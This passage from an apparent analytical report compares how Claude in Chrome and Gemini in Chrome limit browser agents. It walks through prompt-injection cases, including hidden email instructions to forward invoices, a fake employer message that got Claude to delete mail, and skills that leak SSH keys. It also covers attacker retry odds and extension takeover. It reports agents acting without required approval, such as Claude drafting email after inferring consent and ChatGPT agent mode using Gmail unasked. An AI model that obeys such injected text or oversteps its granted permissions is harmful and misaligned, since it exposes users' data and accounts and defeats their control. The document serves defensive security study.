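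| Claude opens the message | Sends the mail site's session cookie and lets the extension read the page | A classifier scans the message for hidden instructions |
| Claude downloads the attached invoice | Allows it under `downloads` | Claude asks the user first |
| Claude opens the accounting site | Sends that site's session cookie | The plan covers the site, though Claude may ask again if it counts as a financial site |
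| Claude types in the amount and the supplier's bank details | Allows it under `debugger` | Claude asks first if it considers the details sensitive |
| The site offers to pay the invoice | Would allow the click | Claude must not click |

Chrome would allow every step, including the payment, so any restrictions on this task come from Anthropic's controls. With automatic approval in the Cowork panel, the user wouldn't see a plan. A classifier would compare each step with the original request, and the user might only have to answer questions about the download and the bank details.

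Suppose the message contains hidden instructions for Claude to forward the user's other invoices to a stranger. Claude could do this from the mail site, which the user has approved. It would have to ask only if the task required a third website, which isn't in the plan. The list of sites wouldn't help here, a weakness it shares with `activeTab`, so the user would depend on the model or a classifier to recognise the trick.

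Neither system stops Claude from seeing more than the task requires. Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and these become part of the conversation. If the subject lines of other messages are visible beside the invoice, the screenshots include those too. The Cowork panel also saves the session to the user's history.

### When the model or the extension fails

The table compares two failures, one in which hidden text misleads the model and one in which an attacker controls the extension. It is partly inferred from Anthropic's descriptions, because Anthropic doesn't say exactly which of its rules are fixed code and which depend on the model's judgement.

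| Limit | Who or what enforces it | If hidden text misleads the model | If an attacker controls the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts the user isn't signed in to in this browser profile | Chrome and the websites | Holds | Holds |
| Browser permissions the extension lacks | Chrome | Holds | Holds, unless an update adds them |
| Approved sites and approval prompts | The extension | Probably holds | Fails |
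| Automatic review of actions | A classifier | May hold | Fails |
| Ban on following instructions in web pages | The model, with help from classifiers | May fail | Fails |

The last column shows why it matters who enforces a limit. If someone took over Anthropic's store account, as an attacker took over Cyberhaven's, they could publish a version of Claude in Chrome with the same access but none of Anthropic's approval prompts. A user who had approved only a recipe site would then be no better protected than one who had chosen "Skip all approvals".

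Chrome's own site controls might not help much. They withhold host permissions, but `debugger` isn't a host permission, so an extension that a user has restricted to certain sites may still be able to control pages on others. Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile that isn't signed in to a bank or other sensitive accounts. This is the most dependable limit available to an ordinary user, because the extension then has no logged-in session for those accounts.

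Anthropic has also connected Claude to the password manager 1Password, in a beta version for Macs. When a site needs a login, the user approves the request with a fingerprint or similar check, and 1Password fills in the password without showing it to Claude, so a misled model can't reveal it. After the login, though, Claude works in a signed-in session as before.

Because Anthropic sets its own rules, it can relax them without a new prompt from Chrome. The 2025 pilot blocked financial sites, but Claude may now open them with permission. Other rules have become stricter. In the pilot, Claude could make purchases if the user confirmed them, but Anthropic's current guide prohibits purchases.

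In May and September 2026, researchers reported that other extensions in the same browser could direct browser agents, including Claude in Chrome. Anthropic told LayerX, the company behind the May report, that it already knew of the flaw and would fix it, according to CSO Online's *Claude in Chrome is taking orders from the wrong extensions* (2026). Anthropic released a fix on 6 May, but LayerX's researchers found it incomplete, according to AI Central. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* reports that Google and Microsoft fixed the flaws affecting Chrome and Edge before the September report came out, and that the researchers earned more than $20,000 in rewards.

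*Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks* (Borah, 2026) distinguishes patchable bugs like these from the authority an agent holds while it works, which remains after any patch. The distinction is useful, but limiting that authority would also make the next bug less harmful. If Chrome confined an agent to two sites, the agent could do damage only on those two, no matter who was directing it.

### Anthropic's prompt-injection tests

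Since Chrome doesn't restrict Claude to the user's task, safety depends largely on how often the model and its safeguards resist hidden instructions. Anthropic has published several sets of results, but the attacks and models differ, so the rates don't form a single trend.

| Test | Model | Success rate without added safeguards | Success rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 pilot | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
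| November 2025, adaptive attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (with the safeguards of November 2025) |
| 2026, attacks from professional testers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026, attacks from professional testers | Fable 5 | Not stated | 0.3% |

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes the first test, which had 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed no confirmation was needed. Claude deleted the user's emails. After Anthropic added its safeguards, Claude recognised the message as likely phishing. Anthropic ran all these tests in an autonomous mode, so they don't measure how many attacks a user would have stopped by refusing approval.

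The pilot also included a smaller set of attacks designed for browsers, such as instructions in form fields that people can't see. The safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7 percent to zero.

In November 2025, Anthropic tested the extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The extension's safeguards now included better classifiers for scanning incoming content. Anthropic wrote that an attack success rate of about 1 percent was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

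By 2026 the evaluation from the pilot period had become too easy. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that none of the evaluation's attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic replaced it with stronger attacks from professional testers. The new defences combine probes, which scan what Claude reads, with the classifier that reviews its actions. Anthropic checked the new attacks that succeeded against Fable 5 by hand and says they all involved low-severity scenarios.

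In November 2025, Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 percent. Against the newer attacks, the best safeguards from the same month cut it only from 17.6 to 16.7 percent. The two tests aren't exactly comparable, because Anthropic also changed the model's settings and how it graded the results. Still, the safeguards apparently worked much better against attacks that Anthropic already knew about, and the 2026 safeguards could also prove less effective against later attacks.

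Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which publishes the model's safety test results, reports that resistance to prompt injection improved more than anything else in its tests of agents. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on browser agents succeeded in the card's 129 scenarios. This is a big improvement on the pilot, but it doesn't rule out a small failure rate. If about 2.3 percent of all similar scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still include no vulnerable ones about one time in twenty. The sample also can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

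### What a low rate means when attackers can retry

An attacker doesn't have to stop after one failure. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a success rate of 0.3 percent per attempt, an attacker has about a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and about a 95 percent chance in 1,000.

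Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist the next. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from a test by the security company Gray Swan that wasn't specific to browsers. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten, and 63 percent with 100. Retrying helped the attacker a great deal, but the success rates were lower than the formula's predictions of about 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for 100.

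Safeguards don't necessarily change this pattern. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its screen, which is similar but not identical to using the extension. Without safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 17.8 percent on the first attempt to 78.6 percent by the 200th. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1 percent. Opus 5 seems to resist repeated attempts much better. In Gray Swan's general test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5 percent against the earlier Opus 4.8.

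Attackers can also make many attempts at once by posting one comment on a popular page. If 10,000 agents read it and it works 0.3 percent of the time, about 30 users are affected, and the attacker doesn't need to know who they will be. When an extension has millions of users, attackers have reason to look for even rare failures, much as they have reason to buy a popular extension.

### Willison's objection and the case for a staged release

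Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, said in August 2025 that he expected that the idea of an agentic browser extension is "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". His main reason was that a language model receives the user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and nobody had found a reliable way to make the model distinguish the two. When Anthropic announced its pilot soon afterwards, he called its approach the most "open-eyed" he had seen but considered an 11.2 percent attack success rate catastrophic. The pilot's default settings required users to approve sensitive actions, but he doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the risks.

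Anthropic argued that it should go ahead because browser agents were inevitable and other companies were already releasing them. It also argued that its own testers couldn't reproduce the range of sites people visit and requests they make. It therefore started with 1,000 users on its Max plan, warned them against using the extension on financial, legal or medical sites, and planned to use what it learned to train its models and classifiers. It opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025 and to Pro, Team and Enterprise plans in December. In 2026 it declared the extension generally available on every paid plan.

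The results since then are better than Willison expected. In December 2025 he used the extension to find a forgotten setting in his account with Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure. Claude took less than two minutes. He called this "a very positive experience", but he had watched every step closely and remained sceptical of browser agents as a category. Automatic approval partly addresses his worry about users, because a classifier now makes many of the decisions he didn't trust them to make. His first objection still stands, because the classifier is also a program that has to judge whether an action is suspicious, and it can be wrong.

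The staged release exposed few users while the known failure rate was high, which is a strong argument for it. But criminals have little reason to target 1,000 testers, so a quiet pilot is weak evidence of what attackers will try against millions of users. Attackers also learn from each release, and Anthropic says it will have to keep finding new attacks before they do.

Anthropic still advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts or to open work accounts that contain sensitive company data. Someone copying invoices into a company's accounts might well be doing both. In its release announcement, however, Anthropic recommends the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals that Claude can't otherwise reach.

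## Gemini in Chrome: site access chosen for each task

Claude in Chrome enforces its own site approvals, so an attacker who took over the extension could remove them. Google makes both Chrome and the Gemini models, so it can build limits on its agent into the browser itself. Parker (2025) explained how the Chrome security team planned to do this in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*.

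Google launched auto browse, the agent in Gemini in Chrome, on 28 January 2026. It was first offered to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States, according to Google's *The new era of browsing*, and Google later added subscribers in India. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reports that testers had used it to schedule appointments and fill in tedious forms. The agent clicks and types in a marked tab of the user's own browser, while a model on Google's servers selects its actions.

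### Agent Origin Sets

Parker calls prompt injection the main new threat to agents in browsers and warns that if a misled agent could open any site, it would in effect bypass Chrome's separation of sites.

Google's answer is to limit each task to certain origins. The planner, which is the Gemini model that reads pages and picks the next action, proposes the sites it wants to use. A separate gating function decides which of them are relevant to the task and puts them into two groups, called Agent Origin Sets:

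- **Read-only origins.** Gemini may read their content.
- **Read-writable origins.** Gemini may also click and type there.

Only read-writable origins can receive what the agent has read. The gating function doesn't see the contents of web pages, so text hidden in a page can't reach it directly. The user can also share a page with Gemini, but the planner still can't add new sites by itself.

### Ordering the ingredients for a recipe

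Suppose a user is reading a recipe and asks Gemini to order the ingredients from a grocery shop. They are also signed in to their email and bank.

Gemini first shows the user a plan. In July 2026, Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* told users to check the plan before clicking "Start Task". Google's April instructions didn't include this step. The user approves the plan, but Google warns that Gemini chooses the sites and may share personal information with them. In this case, the gating function might give Gemini read-only access to the recipe site and read-write access to the shop.

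The recipe page contains an advertisement in a frame from another company's origin. The user sees the advertisement, but under Parker's design Chrome doesn't send it to the model, because its origin isn't in either set. So any instructions hidden in the advertisement never reach the planner, however they are worded.

The shop has no saffron, so the planner proposes a spice shop's site. Before Chrome opens the new site, a model checks whether it is relevant to the task. Chrome also checks the address, because an address can carry private data out of the browser, as the image addresses in the Bang! extension did. If the model wrote the address, Chrome lets the agent open it only if it is a known, public one. The relevance check also applies when a page tries to redirect the tab to a new site.

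To sign in to the shop, Gemini needs the user's permission to use Google Password Manager, which fills in the password without giving it to the model. At the checkout, Gemini stops and asks the user to finish the purchase. According to 9to5Google (2026), the user has to press the buy button.

### Fixed rules and model judgements

Some of these checks are rules that give the same answer every time. Others depend on a model, which can be wrong.

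| Question | How Chrome answers it |
|---|---|
| May the agent click or type on this site? | Fixed rule: the site must be in the read-writable set |
| Does this site belong in a set? | A model judges whether it is relevant |
| May the agent open an address that the model wrote? | Fixed rule: it must be a known, public address |
| Does this site handle banking or medical information? | Fixed list; the user must confirm before the agent goes there |
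| May Chrome sign in with a saved password? | The user decides |
| Does this action serve the user's goal? | A model judges it |
| Is this a purchase, a message or something else with serious consequences? | A mixture of rules and models; the agent should then involve the user |
| Does this page contain a prompt injection? | A model judges it |

A model called the User Alignment Critic, built with Gemini but separate from the planner, judges whether each action serves the user's goal. After the planner chooses an action, the critic receives a description of the action, but not the page that led to it, and approves or rejects it. During a grocery order, for example, the critic should approve adding saffron to the basket and reject opening the user's mail. If it rejects an action, the planner has to plan again, and after repeated rejections the planner can return the task to the user.

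Keeping the page away from the critic protects it from hostile text but also gives it less information. It might approve adding a jar of saffron without detecting that the page had steered the planner to the most expensive one. Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic "directly", and hostile text can still influence it through the planner, which reads the page before proposing an action.

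The sets have the same weakness. Chrome can reliably keep the agent within a list of sites, but the list may be wrong if the judgement that produced it was wrong. Parker doesn't say how often the gating function or the critic makes mistakes, so there are no figures to compare with Anthropic's.

Confirmation is also less certain before a purchase than before the agent opens a bank's site. Chrome uses a list to identify banking sites, but a purchase or message first has to be recognised as sensitive, so Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before these actions.

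### What Google has shipped

The first version was simpler than the design. Parker wrote that it tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tightening them. The agent could therefore probably also click and type on the recipe site in the example, and the rule that hides unrelated frames might not yet apply.

In June 2026, a settings file in Chrome's open-source code (Chromium, 2025) had two protections on by default: the system for checking the agent's moves between sites and the prompt before sensitive sites. The separate confirmation for moves to new, non-sensitive origins was off by default. The code also included a trial mode for that confirmation, in which Chrome would check a new site with Google's server but only record the result. Google can change such settings remotely for groups of users, so the defaults don't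 prove which checks people's browsers were running.

The same files include an option to black out frames from other sites in the screenshots the model receives. The option was part of a new screenshot method, which was also off by default. Google was therefore working on limiting what the agent could see, but the code doesn't show that the limit was in use.

Berschadski wrote in *Future Mode Part 2*, an August 2026 post for business customers, that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task". He also described the critic and the approvals, but didn't mention separate sets of origins for reading and acting. Google doesn't appear to have announced that the read-only set has shipped.

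### Compared with extension permissions

The table compares Parker's full design with a host permission and with `activeTab`, which gives an extension one tab after a click.

| | Host permission | `activeTab` | Agent Origin Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the sites | The developer, though the user can restrict them | The user, by invoking the extension | Gemini proposes them and the gating function approves them |
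| When the grant ends | When the user restricts or removes the extension | When the user closes the tab or leaves the site | When the task ends |
| Whether reading and acting are separate | No | No | Yes, but not in the first version |

Neither extension permission suits an agent that moves between sites nobody could list in advance. If someone is signed in to 40 sites and a task needs two of them, origin sets let Chrome block the agent from the other 38, even if a page has misled the planner.

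Ending access when the task ends also deals with permissions that users grant and then forget. In Chromium's code, each task has its own list of sites the agent may visit. The user must separately confirm a sensitive site even if it is on the list, and Chrome saves the answer to avoid asking again.

The design lacks a clear decision by a person, such as the click that `activeTab` requires. A gating function has to infer from a sentence such as "order the ingredients" which sites the user would accept. Store reviewers can read an extension's manifest before anyone installs it, but they can't check a list of sites that doesn't exist until the user types a request. In Claude in Chrome's classic panel, by contrast, the user approves a plan that names the sites.

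Separating reading from acting is new, and it is useful on sites with comments. If the recipe site is read-only, a hostile comment can't get the agent to post something there under the user's name. But once a site is read-writable, the agent can click and type anywhere on it. Chrome has no rule that allows the agent to use the shop's basket but not its account settings, just as a host permission can't give an extension access to a bank's statements but not its payments.

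### The University of Washington study

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, independent researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how seven products, including Gemini, treat the boundaries between sites. They ran the tests in late January and early February 2026, just as Google was releasing auto browse. They tested OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, both with and without its Agent Mode.

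The researchers built harmless test pages on two domains. One page said a person called Alice liked cats, and a frame in it from the other domain said she liked horses. If an agent answered that Alice liked both, it had read the frame. The researchers also asked agents to read other tabs, fill in text boxes and follow instructions written on a page. They counted an agent as able to do a task if it did it once, and if it refused, they tried at least three times in new chats.

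| Product | Read frames from other sites | Read tabs from other sites | Typed into a page when the user asked | Followed the page's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, with auto browse | No |
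| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

All the agents saw pages as the signed-in user would. Gemini could read what the user had typed into an ordinary text box but not into a password field, while Claude could read both. Claude could also run its own JavaScript in pages, because it is an extension with access to every site.

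Gemini's ability to read the frame fits Parker's statement that the first version didn't track read-only origins. It doesn't prove that statement, because a gating function might have classified a frame about Alice as relevant to a question about Alice. Some of the tests also involved asking Gemini about a page without starting an auto browse task.

The researchers showed that a hostile page could use Atlas in Agent Mode to obtain content from another site. They didn't find a working prompt injection for Gemini, Claude or Comet, but all three had the access that such an attack would need. When an agent has that access, keeping two sites separate depends on the model's resistance to prompt injection. The study didn't measure that resistance. Its simple instructions failed against Gemini, but a more skilled attacker might succeed.

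Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave the companies more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity hadn't replied when the paper came out.

The researchers recommend that people avoid these browsers for now. They consider origin sets the part of Google's architecture that bears most on their question. However, they say it is unclear how Google decides which sites are relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input. They also cite Chrome's extension system as an earlier case in which careful design reduced the danger from hostile websites. One of their proposals is to run a separate, isolated agent for each origin, which would be stricter than letting one agent work across an approved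 set of origins.

The security company Trail of Bits had reached a similar conclusion in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), which recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to AI agents. The company doesn't name the products it tested, because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure.

### Hostile text on a site the task needs

Origin sets can keep out an unrelated advertisement but not a comment on the recipe page, because the comment has the same origin as the recipe and the planner reads both. If the comment contains hidden instructions, the sets should still stop the agent from opening the user's bank site, but only another check can stop it from following those instructions on the grocery shop's site.

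Browser developers discussed this problem at a meeting of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. According to the minutes, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), one participant suggested an "outer envelope", a fixed limit on the sites an agent can act on for a given request. Another objected that a shop could still persuade the agent to pay slightly too much, even with a price limit. The same trick might work on every copy of an agent, whereas people vary in what persuades them.

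The first participant replied that an overpriced sweater was less scary than a shop being able to read the user's email, or a stranger being able to read it through a comment on the shop's site. This is a good argument for origin sets. They can reduce the harm from a possible theft of email to a bad grocery order, although they don't make the agent trustworthy on the sites it uses. The user may also catch the mistake by checking the basket before paying.

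The protection is much weaker when the task needs a site full of private data. Suppose the recipe is in an email from the user's sister. The task needs only that email, but the whole mail site becomes relevant, and that single origin may hold 20 years of messages, including bank statements and password-reset links. If a hostile message misleads the planner, the sets would let the agent read the other messages and pass what it finds to the shop, because data may move from any readable site to any writable one. The critic might reject this, but the protection would then depend on a model's judgement again.

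An agent can also move data between sites without any attack. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the five agentic browsers they tested often did this. For example, a user might ask the agent to write a summary of a page in a text box on that page, and the agent might include private information from another site's frame.

Their solution is to label data with the origin it came from and keep the label as the model processes it. If the agent tries to write the data to a different origin, the browser stops and asks the user. In an open-source browser called BrowserOS, this eliminated the violations in their tests and slowed tasks by only 2 to 6 percent. The browser would have asked before the agent sent the mail to the grocery shop, but also before it copied over the list of ingredients, which the user had asked it to move. Users who have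 to approve many such transfers may stop reading the prompts, and one participant in the W3C discussion called "confirmation fatigue" the biggest problem with keeping people involved.

Another participant suggested that the user grant access to a site such as Gmail when the task starts, and that the agent be logged out of everything else. The user, rather than the gating function, would then decide which sites the agent can use, but the agent would still have access to the whole mailbox. According to Berschadski, companies that use Chrome's paid business version can also apply their rules for preventing data loss to both agents and employees.

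An ordinary user can get closer to least privilege by opening the sister's email and sharing only that page with Gemini. Under Parker's design, Gemini could then use the recipe while the mail site stays out of both sets. But the user has to find the message and know that sharing one page is safer than asking Gemini to look for it.

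## Whether permission systems carry over to agents: surveys and experiments

Google and Anthropic have each described how they limit one browser agent, but their descriptions include little evidence about how well ordinary users handle the choices left to them. Researchers have begun to study permissions for AI agents more generally, but very little of their evidence comes from agents in a signed-in browser. Most comes from chatbots connected to a mailbox, programming tools, assistants that run on the user's computer, and simulations, so it applies to browser agents only by analogy.

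### Research proposals and commercial products

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let permissions differ between users. A rule that a developer sets for everyone can be wrong for many users. For example, a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines would be too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel agent, and too loose for someone who never wants the agent to share a passport number.

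The systems give users very different ways to state what they want:

| How the user states a policy | Systems |
|---|---|
| In ordinary language | 6 |
| By choosing from fixed options, such as "always", "once" and "never" | 5 |
| Not at all, because the system predicts the policy from the request or other context | 5 |
| With labels that mark data as private or public | 3 |
| With structured rules | 2 |
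| With program code | 1 |

One system accepts both ordinary language and fixed options, so the numbers add up to 22.

Twelve of the systems enforce the policy with ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time, and three of those also ask the user to make decisions while the agent works. Others have a model judge each action or write the code that checks it, and one relies on the agent to obey the policy. The system cellmate, designed for browser agents, predicts the policy from context and enforces it with ordinary code. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets similarly combine a model's judgement with a fixed rule.

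Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems and found none that combined low effort for users, mathematically precise policies and enforcement without AI. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which Chrome has allowed for extensions' site access since 2018.

They also tried five commercial products in late May and early June 2026:

| Product | What the user controls | Problem the researchers found |
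|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Sometimes acted without asking under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Approval when the agent needs access | No way to withdraw folder access from an old session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of every action that needs permission | No way to approve anything in advance |
| Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | Approval by default, with optional review by a model | Model review covers the whole session, not chosen tools |
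| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | Used Gmail without asking |

The researchers set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, but Claude created a draft without approval. The browser's log listed the action as needing no approval, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unwanted draft does little harm, but the setting failed to enforce the approval requirement. Chrome doesn't let an extension gain a permission by inferring consent from the user's behaviour.

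Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents mostly offer either frequent prompts or an AI reviewer that users can barely see or control. Of the five products tested, only Agent mode worked in a browser, and it used a remote browser instead of the one where the user is already signed in. The tests also came before Anthropic brought Cowork to Chrome, but the general pattern fits Claude in Chrome.

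### An experiment with user-written rules

Standing rules might avoid both problems, because users could decide once and ordinary code could apply their decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software.

The participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions over a day that included an airport trip. The user's tasks required 11 of the actions, such as booking a ride. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, read the user's bank transactions and post publicly that the user was travelling.

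One group had to allow or deny every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically.

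| | Approval of every action | Review by a model | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (calculated from the counts) |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups allowed nearly all the required actions. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved was too small to distinguish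 from chance.

The main reason is that participants rarely used the rules to decide in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Participants who had written rules approved 67 percent of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group that had to approve each action. It is unclear why. Some of the gap could arise because the strictest participants had chosen "never" and so didn't see those prompts. But that can't explain all of it, because about 60 percent of all overreach in the rule-writing group went ahead, even with the actions that "never" rules blocked included in the total. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the danger.

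The categories were also too broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride the user wanted. Breadth wasn't the whole problem, though. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked nothing participants wanted, yet 23 of the 35 still chose "ask". That choice was reasonable, because they couldn't know what the agent would do when they wrote the rule.

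"Ask" and running an extension on click both put off the decision until the moment of use. But someone who clicks an extension's icon has already decided to use it, while an agent asks the user to approve something they may not have thought of, and agreeing takes one click.

The experiment put nobody's money or data at stake, and a single day of 18 actions can't show how people behave after months of prompts. Yan decided what counted as overreach, but some users may have wanted one of those actions, a call to the airport about their flight, which at least 84 percent of each group approved. The overreach came from the assistant itself, so the results don't show how users respond to prompt injection. Assignment wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules, but the results were similar without them.

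Rules by category also need a way to sort actions into categories. Yan built a classifier that read the descriptions of an agent's tools. In a simulation of "never" rules, it missed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4 percent of those it should have allowed. The task would probably be harder in a browser, because an agent there acts mainly by clicking, and similar buttons can archive a message on one site and delete it on another.

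### What high approval rates show

Most field data on approvals comes from Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked developers by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of these prompts, according to Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026). By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic blames frequent prompts for "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, now the default for Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers, a classifier rather than the user reviews actions.

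If nearly every request is reasonable, a careful person will approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention. Anthropic says that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Yan's results show that the overall approval rate can be misleading. Participants who decided on every action approved about 94 percent of the required actions and 40 percent of the overreaching ones. If only one prompt in 100 had involved overreach, people with the same judgement would have approved 93.6 percent of all prompts (0.99 × 94.1 + 0.01 × 40.3), close to the rate among Claude Code's users, while still refusing most of the overreach.

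Better evidence comes from showing people commands known to be dangerous and counting how many they stop. Hyrax reports that Anthropic did this and testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 percent.

That decline is consistent with fatigue, although the longest sessions may have differed in other ways. But the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even at the start, before they had much reason to be tired. Fewer prompts might therefore help only a little if people can't recognise the danger in a command. Anthropic published the comparison to support making auto mode the default, so independent tests would be valuable. A shopper might also recognise an unwanted purchase more easily than a developer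 recognises a disguised command.

Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes. They may reject a plan because it is a poor way to write the program, not because it is dangerous, so the figure doesn't measure safety. It does suggest that people read a plan more carefully than they read repeated requests to run commands. This favours designs like Claude in Chrome's classic panel, where the user approves a plan that names the sites.

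### Comparing agent skills with browser extensions

Agents also have add-ons called skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular job such as reviewing code. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that built Bang!, collected 42,447 skills from two online marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed 31,132 of them in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. The skills were for programming agents such as Claude Code, not browser agents.

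The paper reports at least one vulnerability in 26.1 percent of the skills. One of its tables lists a rate of 5 to 8 percent for browser extensions, which would make the rate for skills three to five times as high.

The definitions don't support that comparison. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as vulnerable if it contained malicious code, careless code or anything that could make harm easier, even if the developer meant well. Almost half of the vulnerable skills, 12.8 percent of the total, had only low-severity problems, such as requesting more access than the skill needed or failing to specify which version of another program to use. Another 8.1 percent of the total had medium-severity problems, and 5.2 percent had serious ones, such as hidden instructions or code that collected passwords.

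The paper credits its extension rate of 5 to 8 percent to a 2022 study by Eriksson and colleagues. It gives only two counts from that study, 4,410 extensions that stole search queries and 1,349 with a flaw that let attackers run scripts, and doesn't explain how they produce the rate. The counts also cover much narrower problems than excessive access. If excessive access counted as a vulnerability in extensions too, the rate would be far higher, since Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues found that about 60 percent of the extensions they analysed had more access than they needed.

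Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues call their 26.1 percent "comparable" to early findings that about 25 percent of extensions requested dangerous permissions. They cite the 2010 study by Barth and colleagues, but it examined Firefox add-ons, which had no permissions to request. Liu and colleagues thus describe skills as much worse than extensions on one page and about the same on another, and neither comparison is reliable.

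The 26.1 percent is still a useful estimate of how many skills deserve a closer look. In a check against 200 skills that experts had labelled by hand, 86.7 percent of the skills the system flagged had a problem by the study's definition, and the system found 82.5 percent of the skills that had one. Clear signs of malice were much rarer. The researchers found them in 23 of the 87 most suspicious skills.

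### Manifest V3 as a template

Liu and colleagues suggest that Chrome's Manifest V3, which bans remote code and limits what extensions can do, offers a template for agent platforms. The ban on remote code would transfer easily. Of the 1,218 skills they sorted by type, 67 downloaded and ran scripts from elsewhere, and a marketplace could ban this as Chrome did.

The rest of the template fits less well because Manifest V3 bans downloaded code but not downloaded data, and an agent can treat any text it reads as instructions. A developer could follow the ban and still write a skill that has the agent read a web page, then change that page after the review.

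The text inside the package can be dangerous too. In one of the paper's examples, a skill tells the agent to summarise the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and include them in its reply. The skill contains no suspicious code, so a tool that searches for dangerous code would find nothing. In another, a skill for writing documentation has a hidden comment that tells the agent to send the user's files to a server and not mention it. The researchers wrote this example, but 31 of the 1,218 skills matched the pattern.

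Human reviewers could read these instructions. Some are obviously malicious, but others are harder to judge. Liu and colleagues found that their system missed some skills that described harmful actions in innocent terms. A reviewer of an extension can work out what its code will do with a given page, but the effect of a skill also depends on the model that reads it and on the rest of the conversation. The researchers didn't test whether rules like Manifest V3's would make skills safer.

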